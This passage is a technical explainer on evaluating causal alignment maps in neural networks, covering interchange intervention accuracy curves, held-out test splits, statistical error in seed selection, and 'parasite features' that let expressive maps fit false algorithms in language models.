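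We don't know how common such codes are. The onion appeared only in the smallest GRUs, on a task that suits it because the network needs the tokens in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since large language models pack many features into a comparatively small hidden state, but they did not test this.

### A slow climb with no plateau

Mean IIA rose with width when Sutter and colleagues fitted one-layer RevNets to the trained hierarchical equality network. A steady climb should first raise the suspicion that the extra accuracy comes from the map, since each increase in freedom lets it handle more pairs. But accuracy can also climb because the network encodes the variable well in a form that the chosen map classes describe badly. A RevNet layer may approximate a curved surface piece by piece, and a wider layer has more pieces. In that case,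 a class designed for the suspected geometry would plateau early, as the onion intervention did.

Too little training data can also change the slope of the curve. If the training IIA is near 100% for every class and only the test IIA varies, the researcher should train on more interventions before interpreting the slope.

The algorithm may also hold for only some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* offers a way to check this when IIA settles at a middling value. It starts from inputs that the model gets right and a candidate alignment, then groups the inputs by whether they can stand in for one another in swaps. A classifier trained on the groups then sorts new inputs. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the algorithm works perfectly for swaps within a group containing a share $q$ of inputs, and all other pairs match half the time. Then

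$$\mathrm{IIA} = q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q^2),$$

which is 75% when $q$ is about 0.71. The same 75% could come from an algorithm that is slightly wrong everywhere. Repeating the grouping for each map class would show whether a climb consists of whole groups of inputs starting to work or of scattered pairs.

### Flat near chance

A curve that never leaves chance level rules out only the maps that the search could find at the places it covered, not the algorithm itself. The best remedy is a positive control, a similar network in which the search should succeed. The GRUs without feedback served this purpose in the onion study. For feed-forward networks, a researcher could use interchange intervention training to build the algorithm into a network of the same size, then run the same search on it. If the search fails there too, its failure on the original network is little evidence against the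 algorithm.

Training IIA also showed that the ten-layer RevNet probably lacked capacity for the algorithm that copies the first object. The network itself has to be able to solve the task, because an algorithm that solves the task cannot describe a network that fails at it.

### A fall at the expressive end

Overfitting is the usual explanation when IIA falls as expressivity increases, but a fall can also come from a failed search, from map classes that are not nested, or from a loss function that rewards something other than IIA. Scores on the training interventions help to tell these causes apart. The peak is therefore not necessarily the right level of expressivity.

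| Training IIA of the wider class | Training loss of the wider class | Likely cause of the fall in test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| higher than the narrower class's | lower | overfitting |
| lower | lower | the loss and IIA prefer different maps |
| lower | higher | a failed search, or a class that lost some good maps |

More data would probably remove the fall only in the first case. Starting the search over the wider class from the narrower class's best map distinguishes the two causes in the last row, as long as the wider class contains that map.

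The network itself can also affect the curve's shape, as it may have done in the four-layer RevNets' dip at step 1,000 of the 410M model's training. A peak in such a curve is weak evidence of how the network stores anything, so the curve should be repeated at other checkpoints before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

### What the untrained curve adds, and where it misleads

The untrained curve shows the accuracy each map class can reach with a random encoding of the input. In the 410M model, orthogonal maps scored roughly at chance (about 50%) before the model was trained and close to 100% afterward. Eight-layer RevNets scored near 100% both times, so only the orthogonal score depended on training.

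A network can use an algorithm even when the gap between a map's accuracy on it and on an untrained network is small. The ten-layer RevNet scored 100% for And-Or on the network built to use it, but non-linear maps often passed 80% on untrained networks of the same design, so the gap was often under 20 points.

A false algorithm can also produce a wide gap between the trained and untrained curves. A model that has learned English probably has both of the directions that a parasite feature joins, while nothing in an untrained model would consistently link any direction to verb number. The rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs could therefore show a wide gap, which would mean that training mattered, but not that it taught the network this rule.

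A stricter baseline would be a copy trained to do the task by a different algorithm. The And-Or and And-Or-And networks are such baselines for each other, and only the simpler maps showed a clear gap in that comparison.

The gap can also be negative. In the two smallest Pythia models, expressive maps did better before training than after it. Training can make hidden states harder for a map to use, so the untrained curve is not a lower bound on the trained one. The hierarchical equality network shows how this could happen. After training, it gives nearly identical hidden states to inputs that it can treat alike, which makes it harder for a map to tell the individual objects apart when it needs to.

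The size of the gap also depends on the search and the test set. If the map's training on the untrained 31M model had stopped earlier, it would have missed the late drop in loss and produced a large gap not caused by the model. Testing on new names lowered IIA on the untrained 410M model but left RevNets at 100% on the trained one, so a very large gap appeared where there had been no gap, although neither model had changed.

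### IIA above the network's own accuracy

A map that only moves values the network has already computed should not make the network much better at its task. To see why, suppose a network imperfectly follows an algorithm with one True/False variable and two possible outputs. It stores the wrong value of the variable on a share $e_1$ of inputs, and its later layers turn the stored value into the wrong output on a share $e_2$. The answer is wrong when only one of these mistakes occurs, because two cancel out.

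A faithful swap takes the stored value from the source and the later computation from the base. If the two inputs are independent, the output disagrees with the algorithm with probability

$$e_1(1 - e_2) + e_2(1 - e_1).$$

If the two kinds of mistake are also independent within a single input, the same formula gives the network's ordinary error rate, and IIA equals the network's accuracy.

IIA can be slightly higher than the network's accuracy without anything being wrong. If the two mistakes occur at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and never on the same input, the network's accuracy is $1 - e_1 - e_2$, and the IIA of the faithful swap is higher by $2e_1e_2$. For a network with accuracy $a$, this excess is at most $(1-a)^2/2$. A network that is right 80% of the time could therefore have an IIA of 82%, and one that is right 50% of the time could reach 62.5%. The 100% that RevNets reached on untrained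 language models is far outside this range.

The extra correct answers have to come from the map. DAS trains it on the algorithm's answers, and the two hidden states together may contain everything needed to compute them. A flexible enough map can compute the answer and then produce a hidden state that makes the network output it. This is what Sutter and colleagues mean when they say a map may "learn the task". They saw signs of this even with orthogonal maps, which sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy.

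Self-swaps offer a simple check, because IIA on them always equals the network's accuracy on those inputs. If a network gets 50% on self-swaps and 100% on all other pairs, it succeeds reliably only after the map has edited its hidden state.

This test works only when the network makes mistakes. If its accuracy is 99%, IIA cannot be much higher, and a spurious map can score 95% without raising suspicion. The same problem arises when researchers remove every input that the network gets wrong, as Mueller and colleagues did, because the network's accuracy on the remaining inputs is 100%. Researchers who filter should also report IIA on the unfiltered inputs.

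### A linear curve that follows the network's skill

In the 410M model, the orthogonal curve tracks the model's accuracy during training, but the eight-layer RevNet curve does not. Sutter and colleagues write that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, though they say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

The intuition is reasonable because, if the rotations were producing the answers themselves, their score should not depend on whether the model had learned the task. A linear curve also does not rise automatically when a network becomes competent. Linear swaps stayed at 0% in the 64-neuron GRUs, even though the networks reached 97% accuracy.

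This argument has several gaps, though. As a model learns a task, a rotation may also find new pairs of unrelated directions to combine, so the orthogonal curve for a false algorithm might rise at the same time as the curve for the true one. Some orthogonal scores exceeded the model's accuracy, which is another reason for doubt. Researchers have no agreed rule for weighing a rotation's 97% against a RevNet's 100%. DAS with rotations also assumes the linear hypothesis that its results would have to support.

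Fitting orthogonal maps for a few wrong algorithms at the same checkpoints could test the first of these gaps directly. If the curves for those algorithms stayed low while the model's accuracy rose, the linear reading would be much better supported.

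## Which held-out tests keep a curve honest?

A held-out score is stronger evidence the more the test interventions differ from the training ones. A test may use new pairs of training sentences, or names that never appeared in training. An expressive alignment map can memorise the pairs or the names it was trained on, and a test reveals this only if it leaves out whatever the map memorised.

### What each split withholds

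The table lists six ways to build a test set, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| What is new in the test set | Memorising that the test exposes | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings of inputs seen in training | the answer for each base–source pair | a separate code for each input |
| Whole inputs, such as sentences | facts about single inputs | facts about names and words that recur |
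| Entities, such as names or cities | how to read or write each entity | cues from the wording of the prompts |
| Templates | cues from wording and position | a separate code for each value |
| Values of the variable | a separate code for each value | a separate solution for each type of swap |
| Combinations of swapped variables | a separate solution for each type of swap | a general rule that the network does not use |

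The order is only rough. A test on new sentences is always also a test on new pairings, but new cities in old templates and old cities in new templates are separate tests, and a map may pass either one and fail the other. Values can be held out only when the variable has many of them, which rules out True/False variables.

When a researcher holds out random pairs, the test pairs can still contain inputs the map saw in training. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 inputs, which make a million pairs, and withholds a random 20% of the pairs. Each input is still the base in about 800 training pairs, so the map can easily learn something specific to it. If the researcher instead splits the inputs 800 to 200, 640,000 pairs remain for training and 40,000 test pairs consist of two new inputs. The other 320,000 pairs combine a training input with a new one. These are worth scoring separately by whether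 the source or the base is new, because a map that fails only on new sources probably has trouble reading the variable, while one that fails only on new bases probably has trouble writing it.

### New names

Sutter and colleagues tried two of these splits on indirect object identification. In their main experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences, and RevNets fitted even untrained Pythia models. In an appendix, they trained maps for the 410-million-parameter model on one set of names and tested them on a completely different set, swapping at layer 12.

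| Test set | Untrained, orthogonal | Untrained, RevNet | Trained, orthogonal | Trained, RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, familiar names | about chance | near 100% with enough layers | close to 100% | near 100% |
| New names | no alignment | no alignment | fairly high | 100% |

Changing the names removes the most alarming result of the main experiments, at least for this model. The researchers conclude that high IIA on the untrained model may depend on the training and test sets sharing names.

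The reason is probably that the answers are themselves names. To change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi", a swap must produce a hidden state from which the remaining layers rank Kristi's first token above Juana's. In an untrained network those layers have random weights, so which states favour "Kristi" is arbitrary, and a map can learn this only from training examples that contain the name. If there were 100 names, a million interventions with two names per base would show the map each name about 20,000 times. A trained model has layers that can copy a name from the sentence, so the map only needs to change which of the two names they copy.

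The orthogonal maps also lost some accuracy on the trained model. Some of their earlier score may have come from familiar names too.

This result comes from one model, one layer and one division of the names, so it would be worth repeating on the smaller Pythia models, where the untrained curve lay above the trained one. It also leaves the trained RevNet score hard to interpret, because a trained model can copy any name, and a flexible map could steer that ability to match a false algorithm as well as a true one.

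### Tasks in which every test input is new

The same paper notes, in its list of limitations, that the learned maps generalise to unseen test data. "Unseen" there means new draws from the same source as the training data. In the language task, such draws reuse the names, so this result doesn't conflict with the experiment on names. In hierarchical equality, each object consists of four random real numbers, so the same object practically never occurs twice and every test is already a test on new entities.

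The RevNets passed it anyway. The most expressive one scored above 80% on a network with random weights, and memorised objects cannot explain that. Two features of the set-up probably can:

- There are only two outputs. A map needs to learn one way of pushing the network towards True and one way of pushing it towards False, and it can then use them for every input.
- The first layer only multiplies the 16 input numbers by a 16×16 matrix. A random matrix of this kind is invertible with probability 1, so the untrained hidden state still contains the whole input, and a RevNet can compare the first two objects itself.

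A map that has learned the general rule of equality will apply it to new objects. New entities are therefore a strong test when the answer names the entity, but a much weaker one when the answer is True or False. Results from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow either And-Or or And-Or-And confirm this. Ten-layer RevNet maps scored near 100% on new objects even for the algorithm that the network had not been trained to follow.

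The opposite happens with the algorithm that copies the first object into a variable, where a map finds no rule and can only memorise. The ten-layer RevNet got more than 99% of its training interventions right when there were 1,000 of them, but never more than 55% when there were 1,280,000. If each of its inner networks has one hidden layer of 16 units, the whole RevNet has 5,600 parameters, or about 179,000 bits at 32 bits each. That is enough to store 1,000 arbitrary yes/no answers but not 1,280,000.

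The researchers give no test score for the map trained on 1,000 interventions, but it probably did not learn a general rule, because the same RevNet stayed at about 50% on held-out data even when trained on far more data. A curve should therefore show training IIA next to test IIA, since a training IIA of 99% is weak evidence of a general rule if the map could have memorized the answers.

Both experiments fit the remark about generalisation. The maps generalise to new data when a simple rule covers the new cases, whether or not the network uses that rule. They fail to generalise when the task is only a list, such as which name each hidden state makes more likely.

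### New cities, new templates and other questions

The city questions in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset with built-in held-out splits. *RAVEL* covers five types of entity, each with several attributes. Its city data includes 3,552 cities, 150 prompt templates and six attributes: country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

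The dataset has two settings. The Entity setting randomly splits the cities into 50% for training (1,776 cities), 25% for development (888) and 25% for testing (888), and uses the same templates in all three. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and uses the same cities in all three.

Neither setting tests a new city in a new template. Applying both divisions at once leaves one sixteenth of the city–template combinations for that test, which is still a large number.

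A random split of cities also leaves most test languages represented in training, even when the test cities are new. To withhold a value of the language variable, a researcher would remove every French-speaking city from training and then test whether a swap can make the model answer "French". A map that has found where the model represents languages in general should pass this test, but a map that has only learned a separate code for each training language has no code for French.

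RAVEL also changes what counts as success. For a target attribute $A$, the base mentions entity $E$ and the source mentions entity $E'$. Huang and colleagues define two scores:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\text{output}(x, x') = A_{E'}\big],$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr\big[\text{output}(x^*, x') = A^*_{E}\big].$$

Here $x$ is a base prompt about $A$, $x^*$ is a base prompt about another attribute $A^*$, $x'$ is the source, $k$ is the number of attributes, and $A_E$ is the correct value of $A$ for $E$. Suppose the target is the continent, the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo. After the swap, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", which counts towards Cause. It should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French", which counts towards Iso, the isolation score. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

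A useless map can still average near 50% across Cause and Iso. Intervening on an inert block changes no answers, so Iso is 100% and Cause is only the share of pairs in which both cities happen to have the same value. Replacing the whole hidden state can have the opposite effect, with Cause near 100% and a low Iso. A curve for this task should show the two scores separately, because a wider map class could raise Cause while lowering Iso and leave the average unchanged.

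The isolation score is a demanding test for expressive maps. If the swap happens at the city name and the question comes after it, as in "Paris is in the continent of", the map has no access to the question. A map that simply made the network output "Asia" would therefore ruin the answers about language and time zone. Some sources also help because they are Wikipedia sentences that contain no question, such as "Tokyo is a large city", so their hidden states hold no finished answer that the map could copy.

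A low score does not always count against the map. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may store two attributes in a way that nobody can fully separate. For example, a city's country determines its continent. In such cases, there may be no block for which both scores reach 100%.

### Withholding a type of swap

For the algorithm with both equality relations, Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their maps on the same mix of interventions, in which one third swapped the left variable, one third the right, and one third both.

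A stricter test would train only on the single swaps, about 853,000 of the 1,280,000 interventions, and test on the joint ones. If the two blocks hold the two variables, joint swaps should work without being trained on.

For linear maps there is a formula behind this. Let $h_L$ be the hidden state after swapping the left block from one source, $h_R$ the state after swapping the right block from another, and $h_{LR}$ the state after swapping both. Then

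$$h_{LR} = h_b + (h_L - h_b) + (h_R - h_b).$$

With a linear alignment map, the edits from two single swaps add up, so single swaps determine every joint swap. If joint swaps fail, the cause must be how the later layers respond to the sum of the edits. This doesn't hold for RevNets, because their inner networks can respond to a pair of foreign blocks differently than to either block alone. In the construction behind Theorem 1, a list with two foreign blocks is a separate entry from a list with one, and each entry needs its own hidden state, so training only on single swaps would leave all the joint entries unfilled.

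The researcher would plot two accuracy lines on the trade-off curve, one for single swaps on new inputs and one for joint swaps that the search never saw. If the lines stay close for linear maps but diverge for RevNets, the RevNets' extra accuracy on single swaps probably does not come from moving the two variables.

The researcher can also withhold a pair of values. In hierarchical equality, three of the four cases also fit a simpler rule.

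| Left pair equal | Right pair equal | Correct answer | Answer under "both pairs must be equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | True | True |
| yes | no | False | False |
| no | yes | False | False |
| no | no | True | False |

If training never produces the last case, where both pairs differ, a map that has learned the simpler rule gets every training intervention right. Withholding this case fully requires also removing single swaps that lead to it, such as setting the left variable to "not equal" in a base whose right pair already differs. With balanced inputs, this removes a quarter of the interventions, or 320,000 of the 1,280,000.

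The frozen network already answers correctly when neither pair matches, so a map that moves the real variables can pass the test without training on that case, while a map that produces the answer itself can be right only by chance.

No published trade-off curve seems to include either test. Both take little extra work, since they reuse the same inputs and search. Neither applies to an algorithm with a single variable, though the researcher can still withhold one combination of the source's value and the rest of the base.

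### Finding the inputs for which the algorithm holds

A held-out score averages over whatever inputs the test set contains. *Bucketing the Good Apples* shows how much that average can hide. Its method joins two inputs when swaps between them succeed in both directions, then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are joined.

The first example is a small language model, GPT-2 small, trained to compute

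$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3,$$

where each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is true half the time. At one early location, DAS found a direction that matched the output variable $o_5$ on about 78% of swaps. The grouping separated the inputs where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false from those where it is true, and swaps inside either group almost always worked.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the direction carries only $o_3$. If the source's $o_3$ is true, both the algorithm and the network answer True after the swap. If it is false, the algorithm gives the source's value of $o_1 \wedge o_2$ and the network gives the base's. Each of these is true a quarter of the time, so they agree with probability $\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = \tfrac{5}{8}$. The expected IIA is

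$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} = \tfrac{13}{16} \approx 81\%,$$

close to the measured 78%. New inputs from the same distribution would have reproduced that middling score without revealing that the variable was the wrong one. A test set in which $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was always false would have given nearly 100%. Two points on a curve are therefore comparable only if they come from the same mix of inputs.

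In the second example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question like "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis is that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. The researchers swapped the entire hidden state at layer 15 for 512 prompts, and only 24% of the pairs were joined. The successful group was mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one.

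They then tested whether the division carried over to new prompts. IIA was 90% on prompts selected by a rule based on position alone, and 98% on prompts selected by a classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder. The share of joined pairs was 81% and 97%, respectively. These numbers are consistent, since a join needs success in both directions and $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

Testing on new prompts is essential because the search selects groups for high IIA and would find some group even in pure noise. If each pair of 512 prompts were joined at random with probability 24%, the largest fully joined group would have about seven or eight members. A group covering four positions out of ten would have about 200 prompts, far more than chance could produce, but a group of six could easily arise at random.

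The third example uses RAVEL and Llama-3.1-8B. A version of DAS that optimises Cause and Iso together, with a city's language as the target, reached a held-out IIA of only 14.3%. The grouping produced one set of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder with the other languages, where swaps mostly failed.

The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because when the base and source cities share a language, the algorithm predicts that the swap will leave the model's answer unchanged. Swapping a block that has no effect on the output would pass every such test. The groups therefore show only that the swap does little damage between cities that share a language, and the paper reports that it fails between languages. Before treating a group as a region where the algorithm holds, a researcher should check that it contains pairs whose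 answer has to change.

The method could turn one trade-off curve into several, one for each group of inputs, but the researchers have not done this because they fixed the alignment before grouping. The groups would need to come from inputs that no map was trained on, and every map class would need to use the same groups. Otherwise each class would be scored on the inputs that suit it best.

### Choosing on one split and reporting on another

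Researchers building a curve usually choose the seed, layer, token position and intervention size that score highest. If they make these choices on the test set, the reported score is partly due to luck.

The size of the luck depends on the size of the test. For $n$ independent interventions and a true IIA of $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With the 10,000 test interventions that Sutter and colleagues used for hierarchical equality and a true IIA of 80%, this is

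$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10{,}000}} = 0.004,$$

or 0.4 percentage points. A 95% interval is therefore about 0.8 points either way. At 50% the standard error is 0.5 points, and at 99% it is 0.1.

Suppose ten seeds produce ten equally good maps. If their test errors are independent, the best of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The table compares this with the best of 100 candidates, for example from 25 layers at four token positions, and with a test of only 64 interventions. All maps have a true IIA of 80%.

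| Test interventions | Standard error | Average excess, best of 10 | Average excess, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 64 | 5 points | 8 points | 13 points |

With 10,000 test interventions, luck of this kind cannot explain a gap between 50% and 80% accuracy, though it could easily explain a ten-point gap in a study with 64 interventions.

Choosing the best seed on one part of the held-out data and reporting its accuracy on another keeps the reported score from benefiting from luck on the test set. Sutter and colleagues generated 10,000 interventions for evaluation and a separate 10,000 for testing, and RAVEL's three-way split allows the same separation. The best seed will still beat the mean, because the real differences between maps remain.

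The training, seed-selection and test sets must all differ in the same respect. If a researcher tests on new names but chooses seeds on the training names, the choice may favour maps that memorised those names, and the curve will then be too low for map classes that could have done better. Using three disjoint sets of names avoids this.

The standard error above also assumes independent interventions, but pairs that share inputs are not independent. A hundred inputs make 10,000 pairs. If some sources always work and others never do, the test effectively has only 100 observations, and the standard error at 80% is 4 points instead of 0.4. The same applies to names and templates. A test with 20 new names should treat the name as the unit, for example by resampling whole names with all their interventions and measuring how much the score varies.

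Comparing two map classes on the same interventions is more precise than comparing them on different ones. Suppose the wider class alone is right on 3% of 10,000 interventions and the narrower class alone on 2%. The difference is 1 point with a standard error of about 0.22 points, so it is probably real. If both classes score about 80% on separate test sets of that size, the same 1-point difference has a standard error of about 0.57 points and could be noise.

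### What a finite test leaves open

If all 10,000 test interventions succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to inputs like those tested. For example, suppose a network copies $x_1$ to its output, and $x_1$ equals $x_2$ in every available input. An algorithm that copies $x_2$ will pass every test on these inputs. A single input where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ would show that the algorithm is wrong, but the researcher has to think of testing one.

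Some false results also pass every split in the table. One example is a layer where the network has already finished the hierarchical equality task. Let $l$ be 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if not, let $r$ be the same for the right pair, and let $z = l \cdot r$ be the answer. The layer still encodes $l$ and $r$, but the later layers use only $z$ and output True when it is above 0.

One RevNet layer can make it look as if the network still uses them. It keeps $l$ and $r$ unchanged and replaces $z$ with

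$$z' = z + 1 - |l + r|,$$

which is 0 for every input. To test the algorithm, the researcher swaps $l$, with $r$ and $z'$ taken from the base. The inverse map then computes a new answer:

$$z_{\text{new}} = |l_s + r_b| - 1.$$

This is 1 when the source's left value agrees with the base's right value and −1 otherwise, as the algorithm predicts. Swapping $r$ or both variables works the same way. IIA is 100% for new objects and for joint swaps the map never trained on, because the map contains the general rule for comparing two truth values. A linear swap of one coordinate gets at most 12 of the 16 pairs of left and right values correct for the left variable, so the curve would jump at one-layer RevNets and stay at 100%.

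Something like this may explain the results for the third layer of the trained network, where orthogonal maps did much worse than in the first layer and RevNets stayed near 100%. The network computed both relations at some point, so the algorithm may describe its earlier layers correctly. To test whether it also describes the third layer, the researcher can set $l$ and $r$ to 0 in the original hidden state, without using a map, and check whether any answer changes, though here none would.

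## Can a small step up in expressivity already mislead?

The false fit constructed above for hierarchical equality needs a RevNet layer, but much simpler maps can produce false fits in language models. In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues used rotation+linear maps, which add one 2×2 block to a rotation. The maps matched two algorithms on held-out data, but Sutter and colleagues argue that the language models use neither.

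### Two directions and the link between them

A parasite feature joins two directions in the hidden state, both of them unit vectors:

- A **discriminative direction** $\psi_D$ separates the inputs by some property. The projection $\psi_D \cdot h$ is above a threshold $\delta_D$ for every input that has the property and below $-\delta_D$ for every input that lacks it.
- A **steering direction** $\psi_S$ controls the output. The network gives one output whenever $\psi_S \cdot h$ is above a threshold $\delta_S$, and the other output whenever it is below $-\delta_S$.

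For example, $\psi_D$ could separate masculine from feminine subjects while $\psi_S$ switches between singular and plural verbs. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses $\psi_D$ to push hidden states along $\psi_S$, although the network handles the two independently. Independence is hard to define inside a network, so the researchers offer two signs of it. One is that the two properties are unrelated in the training data, as gender and number are in English. The other is that moving a state along $\psi_D$ does not shift the output boundary along $\psi_S$.

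A one-coordinate swap with an invertible linear map can read one direction and write along another. If it reads $\psi_D$ and writes partly along $\psi_S$, it moves the base's state along $\psi_S$ by

$$\kappa\,\big(\psi_D \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big),$$

where the choice of map sets the gain $\kappa$. To imitate the algorithm, the gain has to meet two requirements:

- **Swaps between classes must change the output.** The two states differ by more than $2\delta_D$ along $\psi_D$, and the base may start as far as $M$ from the centre on the wrong side, where $M$ is the largest value of $|\psi_S \cdot h|$. So $2\kappa\delta_D$ must be at least $M + \delta_S$.
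- **Swaps within a class must leave the output alone.** Let $w$ be the largest difference along $\psi_D$ between two inputs of the same class, and $g$ the smallest distance from any state to a steering threshold. Then $\kappa w$ must be less than $g$.

A suitable gain exists when

$$\frac{g}{w} > \frac{M + \delta_S}{2\delta_D}.$$

The condition requires each class to form a tight cluster compared with the distance between the classes, and no state may lie too close to a steering threshold. By the theorem, an invertible linear map then fits the algorithm, provided that $\psi_D$ and $\psi_S$ are not parallel. This holds whether or not the network ever uses $\psi_D$ to decide the output.

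Suppose feminine subjects have projections between 0.95 and 1.05 on the gender direction, and masculine subjects have projections between −1.05 and −0.95. Then $w = 0.1$ and we can take $\delta_D = 0.9$. If every state lies between −1.2 and −0.8 along the verb direction and $\delta_S = 0.2$, then $M = 1.2$ and $g = 0.6$. Any gain between 0.78 and 6 works. If the feminine projections ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 instead, the gain would have to be at least 1.4 and below 0.6, so the theorem would not apply.

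Like the theorem for unrestricted maps, this proof assumes the network already gives the algorithm's answers without intervention. A network that adds correctly satisfies this assumption, but one that uses ordinary English verbs doesn't, so swaps between two feminine subjects fail as they did in the toy gender example.

### When a rotation is enough

A rotation has to write along the direction it reads, so it cannot choose its gain freely. The best it can do is to use a direction halfway between $\psi_D$ and $\psi_S$, which moves the base's state along $\psi_S$ by

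$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\psi_D \cdot (h_s - h_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\psi_S \cdot (h_s - h_b).$$

The proof in the paper's appendix uses the difference of the two directions where it needs their sum. As printed, the swap would steer towards the wrong output, but with the sum the proof holds under the same conditions.

Those conditions are stricter than the ones for linear maps. The threshold $\delta_D$ must exceed $M + \delta_S$, and the spread within each class, summed over both directions, must be less than $2g$. In the example with tight clusters, $\delta_D$ is 0.9 and $M + \delta_S$ is 1.4, so the theorem for rotations does not apply. For it to apply, the genders would have to lie more than 1.4 from the centre on each side.

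Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so a spurious map may also exist where they fail.

### Making gender control verb number

The first experiment tests the gender rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. The prompts are sentence openings such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". All subjects are singular, so the model should continue with "is" after both, but the algorithm requires "are" after a feminine subject. The model handles real gender and number agreement well, and earlier work had used rotations to align both.

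Sutter and colleagues trained maps at the last token of the subject, separately for each layer. They trained on 400 sentence pairs, tested on 50, and swapped one coordinate. When both subjects in a pair had the same gender, the training target was no change in the odds, which avoids the problem with feminine–feminine swaps.

They scored the maps by odds on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the swap had no effect and each additional 2.3 multiplies the odds of the intended verb form over the other by ten. Rotations had a moderate effect. Rotation+linear maps had a much stronger one, with the best result at layer 4.

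The researchers repeated the test on two other models. The table gives the odds at each map's best layer and the corresponding multiple.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation+linear |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 (8 times) | 2.83 (17 times) |
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 (13 times) | 2.46 (12 times) |

On Qwen2, the wider class did better than the rotations at 26 of the 28 layers. On GPT2-medium, the rotations did just as well, so the standard DAS map class was enough to make gender appear to control verb number. The researchers suggest that rotations may find parasites in this model, or that parasites appear only in larger models, but they do not try to decide between the two.

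GPT2-medium also provides a real example of a score that falls as the map class widens. At layer 13, rotations scored 2.13 and rotation+linear maps scored 0.92, probably because the search failed or the map overfit the 400 training pairs.

### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would seriously propose that English verbs agree with gender, so the first parasite does little harm. The second experiment uses an algorithm that researchers had proposed. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes a variable for the carry in two-digit addition, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and increases the tens sum by one if there is a carry.

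If the base is 27 + 64, the answer is 91 and the carry is 1. If the source is 18 + 11, the carry is 0. Swapping the source's carry into the base should therefore make the model answer 81.

Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but the benchmark found no rotation that aligned the model with the carry. Sutter and colleagues trained rotation+linear maps on 34,400 pairs at the last token of the input and tested them on 1,000 others. Rotations again did poorly, but the rotation+linear maps reached high accuracy, peaking at layer 20.

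A researcher could easily take this for a discovery, since a linear map can find real variables that a rotation misses. The jump in accuracy on held-out sums would then seem to confirm that the model stores the carry this way.

Sutter and colleagues tested this interpretation by keeping the layer and the task but changing the algorithm, so that the swap should change the answer by a different number $n$, from 1 to 9. With $n = 7$, swapping a carry of 0 into 27 + 64 should make the model answer 84 instead of 91. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet rotation+linear maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every $n$.

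This is the most useful result in the paper for anyone who reports IIA. The map class can make a carry change the answer by almost any small amount, so its success with a change of 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry in this way. The model may still do so, because a class that can fit false algorithms can also fit a true one.

### Plotting the plane

The 2×2 block acts on only two coordinates, so the researchers could plot what happens anywhere in that plane. At each point, they picked a random test prompt, set its two coordinates to that point, and recorded how the output changed. For the gender rule, they measured the change in log-probability of singular and plural verbs, and for addition, the change in the model's numerical answer.

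| Alignment | Where the original prompts lie | Where the output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender controlling verb number | in a region where nothing changes, separated by gender along one diagonal | on either side, along the other diagonal |
| Carry in addition | in a region where nothing changes, separated by carry along one diagonal | on either side, by +10 or −10, along the other diagonal |
| Genuine number agreement | singular and plural subjects each in the region for their own verb form | at the boundary between the two groups |

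For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement and got odds of 4.3 at layer 2. In number agreement, the direction that separates the prompts can also be the one that changes the verb, whereas these directions are at right angles for the two suspected parasites.

The plot for the gender rule could hardly have looked different, because all the subjects are singular and no prompt can start in the plural region. The plot for addition is more informative, because the model solves that task. A real carry variable is either 0 or 1, so it could explain why an answer goes up by ten only when the sum had no carry. The researchers chose their prompts at random, so the region where answers go up by ten presumably also includes sums that already had a carry. A direction that adds ten to whatever the model was about to answer therefore explains the region better.

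The right angle is a weaker sign than the position of the prompts. An invertible linear block can change the angle between two directions, and Sutter and colleagues do not require a parasite feature's directions to be perpendicular. But stretching the plane does not change whether a prompt already lies in the region for its own answer.

### Deleting the plane

If the model needed the two coordinates for addition, deleting them should cause errors. The researchers removed the plane they span from the hidden state at layer 20 and let the model finish.

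| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| No deletion | 99.1% |
| Deleting the plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| Deleting a random plane, ten trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the plane were the only source of the carry, the loss in accuracy would be much larger. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 add up to more than 9, so a model that had lost the carry and treated all sums alike would get at most about 55% of random sums right. The actual loss is 0.3 percentage points. That is somewhat more than random planes cause, so the plane may have a small role, but the model can clearly add without it.

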